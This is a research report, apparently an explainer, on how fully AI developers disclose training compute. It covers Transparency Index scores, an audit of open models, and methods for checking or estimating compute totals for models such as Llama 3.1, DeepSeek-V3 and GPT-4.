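| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 12 | 41 | 39 | 1 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0 |
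| DeepSeek (R1) | – | – | 32 | 4 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 54 | 60 | 31 | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | – | – | 26 | 1 |
| Mistral (Medium 3) | – | 55 | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney (V7) | – | – | 14 | 0 |
| xAI (Grok 3) | – | – | 14 | 1 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | 2.3 |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, earned every compute point. The other 11 companies earned 12 of the 99 points available to them, seven of them for naming the compute provider. That was the only compute point for Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI, which all said they used their own computers. DeepSeek also earned points for disclosing duration, hardware and internal allocation, but not the point for total compute.

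Only IBM and Writer published a total that met the requirement, and their models were cheap to train. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for Granite 3 8B, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer reported $7–8 million for its model. By comparison, Anthropic's remarks about Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most opaque about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute. The average compute score of 26% therefore overstates disclosure for the models that regulators and rivals care about most.

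Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, earned four of a possible 45 compute points between them. The Forum has published a method for counting training compute, so these companies have a way to calculate a total. Google told the Index team that it endorses the method but does not publish the results. It argued that a competitor could combine a FLOP figure with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data to learn more about how Google builds its models. Google explained the competitive risk in more detail than OpenAI did for GPT-4, but this too is a weak argument against publishing only the total.

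### How much disclosure fell in 2025

The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies. The nine companies in both editions fell by 5 or 6 points on average, from about 55 to 49. Several of the companies that left the Index had scored well in 2024, including the top scorer, with 85, while the four newcomers averaged only 22 in 2025.

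Even that smaller fall partly reflects who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports written by the team score about half as much as those written by companies. This is partly because companies can include unpublished information. Companies unwilling to write a report may also be more secretive anyway. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

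The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only one or two points on average. Five of them scored lower, with Meta falling by 29 points, OpenAI by 14, and the other three by less than 10 each. Rises of 31 points for IBM and 16 for Writer offset most of these losses.

The questions also changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024, while 55 are new. The team adapted the other 36 from earlier ones and made some of them stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total scores how much of a company's change came from the new questions and how much from its own disclosure.

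A like-for-like comparison would count the points that the nine returning companies earned each year on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues examine these answers but publish only examples, so no like-for-like score exists. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because most companies had a different flagship model by 2025. Mistral, for example, went from the open-weight Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3, and lost all 15 of its points for the resources used to build the model.

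Some developers disclosed less about compute in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 published a training compute total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave none for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, though this omission matters much less for estimating total training compute.

In 2024, Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025, it reported a total of 7.38 million H100 chip-hours for its Llama 4 models, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a partial loss because the hardware indicator requires the number of chips. However, chip-hours are more useful than a chip count alone for estimating compute.

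Disclosure therefore got worse at some companies, including on compute, but the headline 17-point fall greatly exaggerates the change. The 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 needs similar caution, because much of it came from the switch to company reports.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Stanford CRFM's page still presented it as current in late July 2026, and there was no sign of a successor by early December. References to a 2026 edition may exist because Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in a journal that year. The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, so they don't reflect later disclosures such as Anthropic's statement of December 2026, which gave no total and would not have earned the point for the final training run anyway.

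### The October 2026 audit

Islam and Zaman asked whether developers keep disclosing the same information from one release to the next. They applied 24 of the 2025 Index's indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is one release or several versions that a developer documented together. They kept the indicators' wording fixed and considered only pretraining, which removes two of the problems with comparing editions of the Index.

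ChatGPT extracted the relevant passages from technical reports and other official documents and proposed scores. Both authors then checked every decision. The second author reviewed the existing records instead of scoring the models afresh, so the audit does not measure how often two people scoring independently would agree.

Ten families had more than one entry, which allowed 24 comparisons between a release and the next one in the sample. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across all indicators, later releases lost 38 points and gained 28. A lost point means that neither the later release's documents nor any earlier ones they explicitly relied on met the requirement. It does not necessarily mean that the developer withdrew anything.

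Four of the 24 indicators concern compute, and together they account for 10 of the losses and six of the gains.

| Indicator | Entries that met it, out of 41 | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| Provider | 17 | 2 | 4 |

Most of the changes therefore concerned which chips a developer used or who supplied them. The indicator for total compute changed only twice, both times in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family. OLMo 2 gained the point, and OLMo 3 lost it along with the point for the compute provider. OLMo 3 also gained three points and lost one on other indicators, so both releases scored 17 out of 24 and the overall scores did not reveal the loss of the compute total.

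OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, from the chip maker Cerebras, were the only entries to meet the requirement on final training compute. Reports for some of the other 39 gave chip-hours or a compute budget but did not explain the method, as with Llama 3.1, or specify which stages of training the number covered.

A reader can often calculate a total even when the report states none. Developers had released the parameters of all 41 entries, and 37 entries met the requirement on data size. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, failed the indicator for final training compute, but Alibaba reported that the largest version has 22 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. The calculation works only if the token count includes any repeated passes over the same data, and a report can meet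 the data-size requirement without saying whether it does.

For the same reason, a falling score does not always mean that compute has become harder to estimate. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points to 3 over six entries, but it disclosed the size of its training data for all six. It lost points on other information, such as how it processed its data and how many chips it used.

The sample consists of 27 open-weight entries and 14 whose developers also released training code and substantial information about the data. It contains no closed models, so the audit provides no evidence about GPT, Claude or Gemini. It also leaves out many open models, because Islam and Zaman generally required a technical report. That probably favours better-documented releases. Only two entries met the requirement on final training compute, and even that may overstate how common such disclosure is.

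### Using a score to check a figure

A developer gets the point for its final training run only if it publishes a total and describes how it arrived at that figure. The Index team scores the answer against the wording of the indicator. It does not check whether the total is true, and it has no access to the developer's chips or training records. A developer could therefore get the point with a false total and a plausible description of its method.

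A low score also does not reliably indicate how well outsiders can estimate total training compute. xAI earned one compute point out of nine for Grok 3, but Epoch AI rates its own estimate for that model as high-precision. Alibaba also earned one point, although it published enough to calculate Qwen3's pretraining compute. OpenAI's score of zero for o3 does reflect a lack of information, and Epoch AI gives no figure for that model.

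The published reports are more useful than the scores for someone checking a figure. If a company earned the point for its final training run, its report should contain the total compute and the method used to get it, which the reader can test against other evidence. If it didn't, its answers on parameters, data size, chip-hours and hardware may still contain enough to calculate a total.

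## Checking a published total against the model's details

Outsiders can calculate a compute total from a developer's published details in two ways. They can count the operations that the model's size and training data require, or work out how much arithmetic the chips did while they ran. If a developer publishes enough for both, the results should roughly agree. A large gap means one of the published numbers is wrong or the numbers cover different work. Meta published enough for this comparison on Llama 3.1 405B, as did DeepSeek on V3, whose reported cost set off a public dispute in early 2025.

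### Counting operations

The standard formula for a language model, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from doing one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, three times. The forward pass does this arithmetic once, to compute each layer's output. The backward pass does it twice, once to find how the model's error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the same calculation for the previous layer, and once to find how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which shows how to adjust them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists these three calculations for each layer.

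The token count must include repeated passes over the same data, for which Epoch AI adds a separate term to the formula.

The formula leaves out part of the attention operation, in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. These comparisons use no parameters and take more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Nvidia counts the operations in Llama 3.1 405B layer by layer and gets 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token for texts of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. Nvidia's figure is somewhat high because it includes comparisons with the whole text, while a language model needs only the tokens that came before. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from DeepSeek, gives 2.45 × 10^12 FLOP per token for the same model and texts of 4,096 tokens, less than 1% above the formula. The omission is therefore small for a large model and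 texts of ordinary length.

The formula also leaves out any operations that the chips repeat to save memory. It covers post-training only if the token count does.

### Counting hardware

The other formula starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The first two terms multiplied together give the chip-hours. Developers often don't report utilisation, which makes this estimate less reliable, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

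Utilisation can vary a good deal even for one model on one type of chip. Meta reports 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Nvidia reached 54% with the same model in a short benchmark on 2,304 H100s. Applying Nvidia's rate to Meta's chip-hours would give a compute total about a third higher than using 40%.

Counting hardware is the better method when a developer withholds the number of tokens, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. It can also capture work that a token count misses, such as post-training, if the developer included that work in the chip-hours. However, chip-hours may include time when chips were idle after a failure, which inflates the total.

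### Llama 3.1 405B

The inputs for both calculations come from Meta's paper and from the model card, which Meta released with the model.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, all active | 405 billion | Paper |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.6 trillion | Paper; the model card gives "15T+" |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million on the H100 | Model card |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | Paper |
| Pretraining compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Paper |

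At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published total to two digits. Meta doesn't explain how it got its figure, but the match suggests that it used the same formula. If so, the published total was calculated from the parameter and token counts and is not additional evidence.

Estimating compute from hardware use is a more useful test because it uses different inputs. Meta's utilisation figures are for 16-bit precision, at which the H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 30.84 million chip-hours gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the published total.

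Several differences in scope could explain the gap:

- **Lost time.** Meta reports 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the lost time, the hardware total could fall to as little as 4.0 × 10^25.
- **Attention.** Meta's utilisation figures may count attention operations that the formula leaves out.
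- **Long texts.** Near the end of pretraining, Meta used about 800 billion tokens to teach the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The paper describes this as following the main stage, so these tokens may not be among the 15.6 trillion. They would add 5% to the token count and more than 5% to the compute, because attention takes so much arithmetic at that length. By Nvidia's formula, a token in the longest texts takes more FLOP for attention than for all 405 billion parameters.
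- **Post-training.** The model card defines its chip-hours as the total needed to train each model, while the published compute total covers only pretraining.

Recomputation probably explains little of the gap, since Meta says it didn't use recomputation when pretraining on texts of 8,000 tokens. Lost time and attention computation could account for most of the gap, so it is not a sign of misreporting.

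Other details in the paper also fit. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, which would have needed at least 78 days to run for 30.84 million chip-hours. That is long enough to include the 54-day period in which Meta counted interruptions. Meta planned 1.2 million training steps, with the number of tokens per step rising from 4 million to 16 million. The full schedule would have used 16 to 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta reports. An accidental error in the token count would probably have shown up in one of these comparisons.

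### DeepSeek-V3

Only 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B.

The formula is less accurate here because attention makes up a larger share of the computation when few parameters are active. Zhao and colleagues put V3 at about 250 billion FLOP per token with attention included, compared with 222 billion from the formula. Their figure would raise the pretraining total to 3.7 × 10^24.

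DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining but no utilisation, so a reader can't calculate a second total without assuming a utilisation figure. Calculating the utilisation that the published numbers imply is more informative. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that complied with American export controls at the time. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 has the same computing speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips.

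| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Implied utilisation at 16-bit peak speed | 35% | 35% |
| Implied utilisation at 8-bit peak speed | – | 17% |

V3 has two figures because DeepSeek trained it at mixed precision. The chips performed most of the large multiplications on 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed, and used longer formats for attention and a few other sensitive steps. The fairest figure is therefore between 17 and 35%, and probably closer to 17%. In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated 23% at 8-bit precision, but it assumed that DeepSeek used a slower variant of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues later described.

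This utilisation is low compared with the usual 30 to 50%, but slow communication between chips is a plausible reason. V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, and most of those experts are on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic went over the slower network between servers, just one of the several transfers in each layer would take about 11 days of the 54-day run. DeepSeek reduced the delay by keeping more of the traffic within servers and by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. Low utilisation also means that the chips had more than enough time to do the reported work, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had been so expensive rather than so cheap.

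However, the comparison shows only that DeepSeek's reported training speed is realistic, not that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly the 2.664 million chip-hours it reports. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated its chip-hours from the token count. If so, an error in the token count would change the operation count and the chip-hours by the same proportion, and the implied utilisation would still be 35%.

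### The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In the V3 report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

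DeepSeek's figure is what the final run would have cost on rented chips. It excludes salaries and the cost of buying its own chips. DeepSeek stated that the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments.

The dispute began after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the apparently low cost of DeepSeek's training had cut Nvidia's market value by $600 billion in one day. TechSpot said the claim was about R1, although the $5.576 million was for V3. Epoch AI noted that people often confused V3's pretraining with the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1.

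The best-known challenge came on 31 January from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In its newsletter, Patel and colleagues called the headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting one item from a parts list as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them.

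These estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's figure. Patel and colleagues did not offer a different number of chip-hours for V3, and their main objection was that the $5.6 million excluded research, as DeepSeek had already said. They also report that DeepSeek shares its chips with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two use them for trading and running models as well as for research. TechSpot nevertheless presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs". That figure is a reasonable guide to how much computing DeepSeek had available, but not to the cost of training V3.

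Epoch AI examined the narrower question of whether V3's training run could have been as small as DeepSeek reported. It found that the cluster size and cost were about what it would expect for a model with V3's design, and it found no evidence of underreporting.

The omitted research could still have used a lot of compute. DeepSeek's report describes a test of one technique, 8-bit arithmetic, in which DeepSeek trained trial models at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision. The larger trial model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek trained it on a trillion tokens at each precision, the two runs took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of V3's pretraining compute.

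Nobody outside the company can total the rest of its compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute in published experiments behind 36 techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett's total for all the models in the original Transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate for one of them. Barnett treats such totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because papers leave out many failed and preliminary experiments.

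In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek confirmed that the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. They said that regulatory constraints had limited the network to just over 2,000 chips, although its design allowed for 16,384. This is compatible with the SemiAnalysis estimate, because that estimate covered all the chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer in several locations.

DeepSeek first published a training cost for R1 in September 2025, in the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature*. CTV News reported the cost as $294,000, using 512 H800s. That was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The updated paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives enough detail to reproduce the $294,000. DeepSeek ran the 512 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and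 for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which costs $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a smaller model using A100s, and the $294,000 appears to exclude that work.

These figures are much lower than outsiders had expected. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for R1, including the stage that produced R1-Zero, which it put at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. To do that much computation in 198 hours, the 512 chips would have had to run at 84% of their peak 8-bit speed, which is not realistic. Either DeepSeek's chip-hours are too low or Epoch AI's estimate was too high. The second is more likely, because Epoch AI had to guess how many questions and answers DeepSeek used at each step and warned that this could make its result wrong by a factor of two.

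Patel and colleagues had suggested instead that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the original paper because the figure would reveal that the company had more chips than people believed. The figure DeepSeek eventually published does not show this, though DeepSeek is also the source of that figure.

Erben and colleagues had put post-training at about 20% of R1's compute budget, which matches the ratio between Epoch AI's January estimate and V3's pretraining compute. If DeepSeek's later figures are right, the share was much smaller, because the 147,000 chip-hours are about 5% of what V3 took.

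### What outsiders can verify for themselves

The parameter count is the only input to these calculations that outsiders can check without relying on the developer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with about 3.19 billion parameters each, plus 4.2 billion in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. These add up to 405.8 billion, which confirms the model's size.

Outsiders have done the same for V3. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) adds up V3's parameters layer by layer and reaches 671 billion. Epoch AI used the released configuration file to confirm that about 650 billion of them belong to the experts that V3 chooses between. The layer sizes also confirm the number of active parameters, which matters more for compute. The eight experts chosen in each layer, the one expert that every token uses, and the parts of the model outside the experts add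 up to about 37 billion.

The weights contain no record of the number of training tokens or chip-hours. The training data would help outsiders check the token count, but neither Meta nor DeepSeek released it. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, nothing is known about the data Meta used for Llama 3.1.

A developer could therefore understate its compute without creating any inconsistency. Suppose Meta had reported half as many tokens (7.8 trillion) and half as many chip-hours (15.4 million). The operation count would fall to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the implied utilisation would stay at 35%, and the parameter count would still match the weights. Meta would also have had to change smaller details, such as the number of training steps, but it controls those numbers too.

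Changing only one number is riskier, but even a large change could still be consistent with the other figures. If Meta's chip-hours are correct, utilisation of 30 to 50% would mean about 14 to 23 trillion tokens. The range is wider for V3 because of its 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% of 8-bit peak speed, DeepSeek's chips could have processed nearly three times as many tokens as it reported, although slow communication between chips makes that rate unlikely.

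The comparison can still expose a careless false claim or a difference in scope, such as the one behind the 16% gap for Llama. But a rival that suspects deliberate understatement needs evidence from outside the developer's documents.

### Model quality as a check on tokens

Outsiders can't count the tokens, and checking whether the reported number is normal for a model of that size doesn't help much. A common rule, based on DeepMind's Chinchilla work, is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the rule to V3's 671 billion parameters and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the reported 14.8 trillion. Its formulas then predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, also close to DeepSeek's figures.

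But the match on tokens may be a coincidence. The rule comes from models in which every parameter was active. For V3's 37 billion active parameters, it would give only 0.74 trillion tokens. Developers also often ignore the rule, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3.1 models, or 39 tokens per parameter for the largest and nearly 1,900 for the smallest.

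A model's quality is better evidence. A model of a given size generally improves as it trains on more tokens, so a very good model is unlikely to have trained on very few. Meta's forecasts show how regular this relationship can be. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models with up to 10^22 FLOP each and used them, along with its older Llama 2 models, to predict the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low, even though the large model took almost 4,000 times as much compute as the biggest of the small ones.

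Outsiders can't make such precise comparisons because they don't have a series of small models trained on the same data with the same methods. They have to compare models from different developers, which can be misleading. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scores much lower. Epoch AI says this was one reason people doubted DeepSeek's figures. It attributes the difference mainly to improvements in V3's design, and thinks DeepSeek may also have had better data.

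Better methods can easily hide a twofold error in the token count. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and Patel and colleagues cite a fourfold fall. At those rates, a developer six to eight months ahead in its methods could match a rival's model with half the compute. A developer can also raise its model's scores by training it on another model's outputs, as DeepSeek did when it used a version of R1 in V3's post-training.

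A model's quality is therefore useful mainly for ruling out token counts that are far too low. If Meta had said that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 1.5 trillion tokens, the model's scores would have made that hard to believe, but they would not have shown whether the true number was 8 trillion or 15.6 trillion.

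## Estimating a total that the developer withholds

When a developer publishes neither a training compute total nor the numbers needed to calculate one, outsiders have to use indirect evidence. Journalists and analysts sometimes report how many chips a developer used and for how long. Company staff compare a new model with an older one. Anyone can test the finished model, or look at its price and speed. Epoch AI uses all these kinds of evidence, sometimes for the same model, and the resulting estimates can differ several-fold.

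### GPT-4 and the leaked figures

GPT-4 is the best-documented case because someone leaked the details that OpenAI had left out of its technical report. Four months after the release, Patel and Wong (2023) described the model's size, training data, hardware and cost to paying SemiAnalysis subscribers in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources". The figures also circulate in free copies, such as *GPT-4 Tokens*, and in summaries, such as *Everything We Know About GPT-4* by the software company Klu. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm them.

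| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | About 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| Duration | 90–100 days |
| Utilisation | 32–36% |
| Parameters | About 1.8 trillion, with several hundred billion active |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP |

The hardware formula gives a total close to the leaked one. At the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, 25,000 chips running for 95 days at 34% utilisation perform 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The low and high ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

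The other formula uses the number of active parameters, and "several hundred billion" is a vague figure for it. With 13 trillion tokens, 200 billion active parameters would give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and 400 billion would give 3.1 × 10^25. About 276 billion would give the leaked total.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets of inputs come from the same leak. Whoever compiled the figures may also have worked out the utilisation from the total, which would make the hardware calculation circular. Dividing 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP by the most that 25,000 A100s could perform gives 32% for 100 days and 35% for 90 days, almost exactly the leaked range. A safer calculation ignores the leaked utilisation and assumes the usual 30 to 50%, which gives 1.9 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

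Epoch AI's own estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is not independent confirmation either, because it relies on second-hand reports of GPT-4's hardware and training time, according to its methods page. People can easily overlook caveats like this when they reuse a number. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also from Epoch AI, Lee (2025) refers to the 90 to 100 days "it took to train the original GPT-4" and mentions only in a note on methodology that the duration is an estimate.

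The leaked figures are consistent with one another, which carelessly invented figures probably would not be, and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable working estimate of GPT-4's training compute. But the estimate is no more reliable for being widely repeated, since the sources that repeat it all seem to rely on the same few reports.

### Reading compute from test scores

For most closed models, nobody has leaked the hardware or the training time. Epoch AI then often turns to benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Models with more training compute generally score higher, so an unknown model's scores give some idea of its compute. Epoch AI calls this imputation and does it in five steps:

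1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known training compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against compute to the models with known compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from the different benchmarks.
5. Test the method by removing a model with known compute, estimating it from the others and comparing the result with its actual total.

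If there is other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had, Epoch AI combines it with the result.

The curves are S-shaped (sigmoid), because scores start low, rise as compute grows and then flatten as they approach the maximum. A simple version is:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of training compute to base 10, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and k is how steeply the curve rises. Estimating compute means solving this equation for x:

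x = m + (1/k) × ln(score ÷ (100 − score))

Estimates are less accurate where the curve flattens near the top, because a small change in score there corresponds to a large change in compute. On a hypothetical benchmark with m = 24.5 and k = 2, an increase in score from 80% to 82% raises the estimate by 16%, from 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An increase from 95% to 97% raises it by 85%, from 9.4 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Once the leading models score close to 100%, a couple of lucky answers or badly written questions can therefore nearly double an estimate.

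The table shows the results of Epoch AI's test on models with known compute. For the last three rows, Epoch AI removed the entire Llama 3 family from the data at once.

| Model removed | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
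| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Across all the models tested, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI describes such estimates as fairly speculative but still useful. It bases its figures on them for Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25).

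The main weakness is that a model trained efficiently can look the same as one trained with more compute. DeepSeek-V2 scored about as well as expected for a model with nearly five times its compute, so the method overestimated its compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by leaving out reference models less efficient than the Llama 3 family, since the closed models it is estimating were probably more efficient than Llama 3. It did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released that model later than the others, and better algorithms would have inflated the estimate.

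The average error may also be higher than 2.2 for closed models. The models listed above are all open-weight, and a closed model could differ from them more than they differ from each other, for example because its developer used better data or trained it on a larger model's outputs.

A high estimate from test scores is poor evidence against a developer's claim to have used little compute. If many of Anthropic's recent gains came from better algorithms, as McCandlish says, estimates based on Claude's scores would be too high. For a similar reason, Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude imputed totals when they study how benchmark scores depend on compute.

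Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them by user preference. People preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta reported training with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Since OpenAI and Google also had more computing power available, Epoch AI concluded that Sora and Veo 2 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it gave no totals.

### Inferring size from price, speed and knowledge

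A model's price and speed give clues about how many parameters it has. To generate a token, the chips must load the parameters they use from memory, so a model with more active parameters is generally slower and more expensive to run. Patel and Wong calculated that eight H100s could not run a one-trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second if it used every parameter for every token. They believed that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and ran at human reading speed on older chips, so they inferred that it used only some of its parameters for each token.

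Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, applied this reasoning to later models:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Up to about 55 | $30 | – |
| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion |

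Erdil modelled what it would cost to run scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 at $3 per chip-hour. A version had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to match GPT-4o's speed and price. Erdil warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two, partly because outsiders don't know how much OpenAI charges above its costs. The estimate also depends on the leaked figure for GPT-4's size. If GPT-4 had only 1 trillion parameters, the estimate for GPT-4o would be 125 billion.

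Even with an exact parameter count, outsiders would also need the number of training tokens and the share of parameters used for each token to calculate training compute. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters and used all of them for each token, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would imply about 32 trillion training tokens. If it used only half of them, the same estimate would imply about 63 trillion, and outsiders cannot tell from price and speed which is right.

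Comparing prices from different years is even riskier, because the cost of running models has fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year for frontier models. A model that costs a fifth as much as one from the year before may therefore be no smaller. It could be running on better chips or software, or the developer could have cut its profit margin.

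A newer method estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, on subjects such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the work of rarely cited computer scientists. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so they have to be stored in its parameters. Li fitted a line relating score to size for 93 open-weight models, then used it to estimate the size of closed ones.

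This method avoids one weakness of using ordinary benchmarks to estimate size, which is that newer models reason better than older ones of the same size. Li found no significant change over time in how many questions about obscure facts a model of a given size answers correctly. The estimates are still imprecise, with a 90% range of about a factor of three either way. In tests on open-weight models, 72% of them were within a factor of two of the true size. The method will also underestimate the size of a closed model that declines to answer some questions.

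The bigger limitation for estimating compute is that Li's scores track a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count more closely than its active parameter count, which the compute formula uses. Kimi K2's total count is about thirty times its active count.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok

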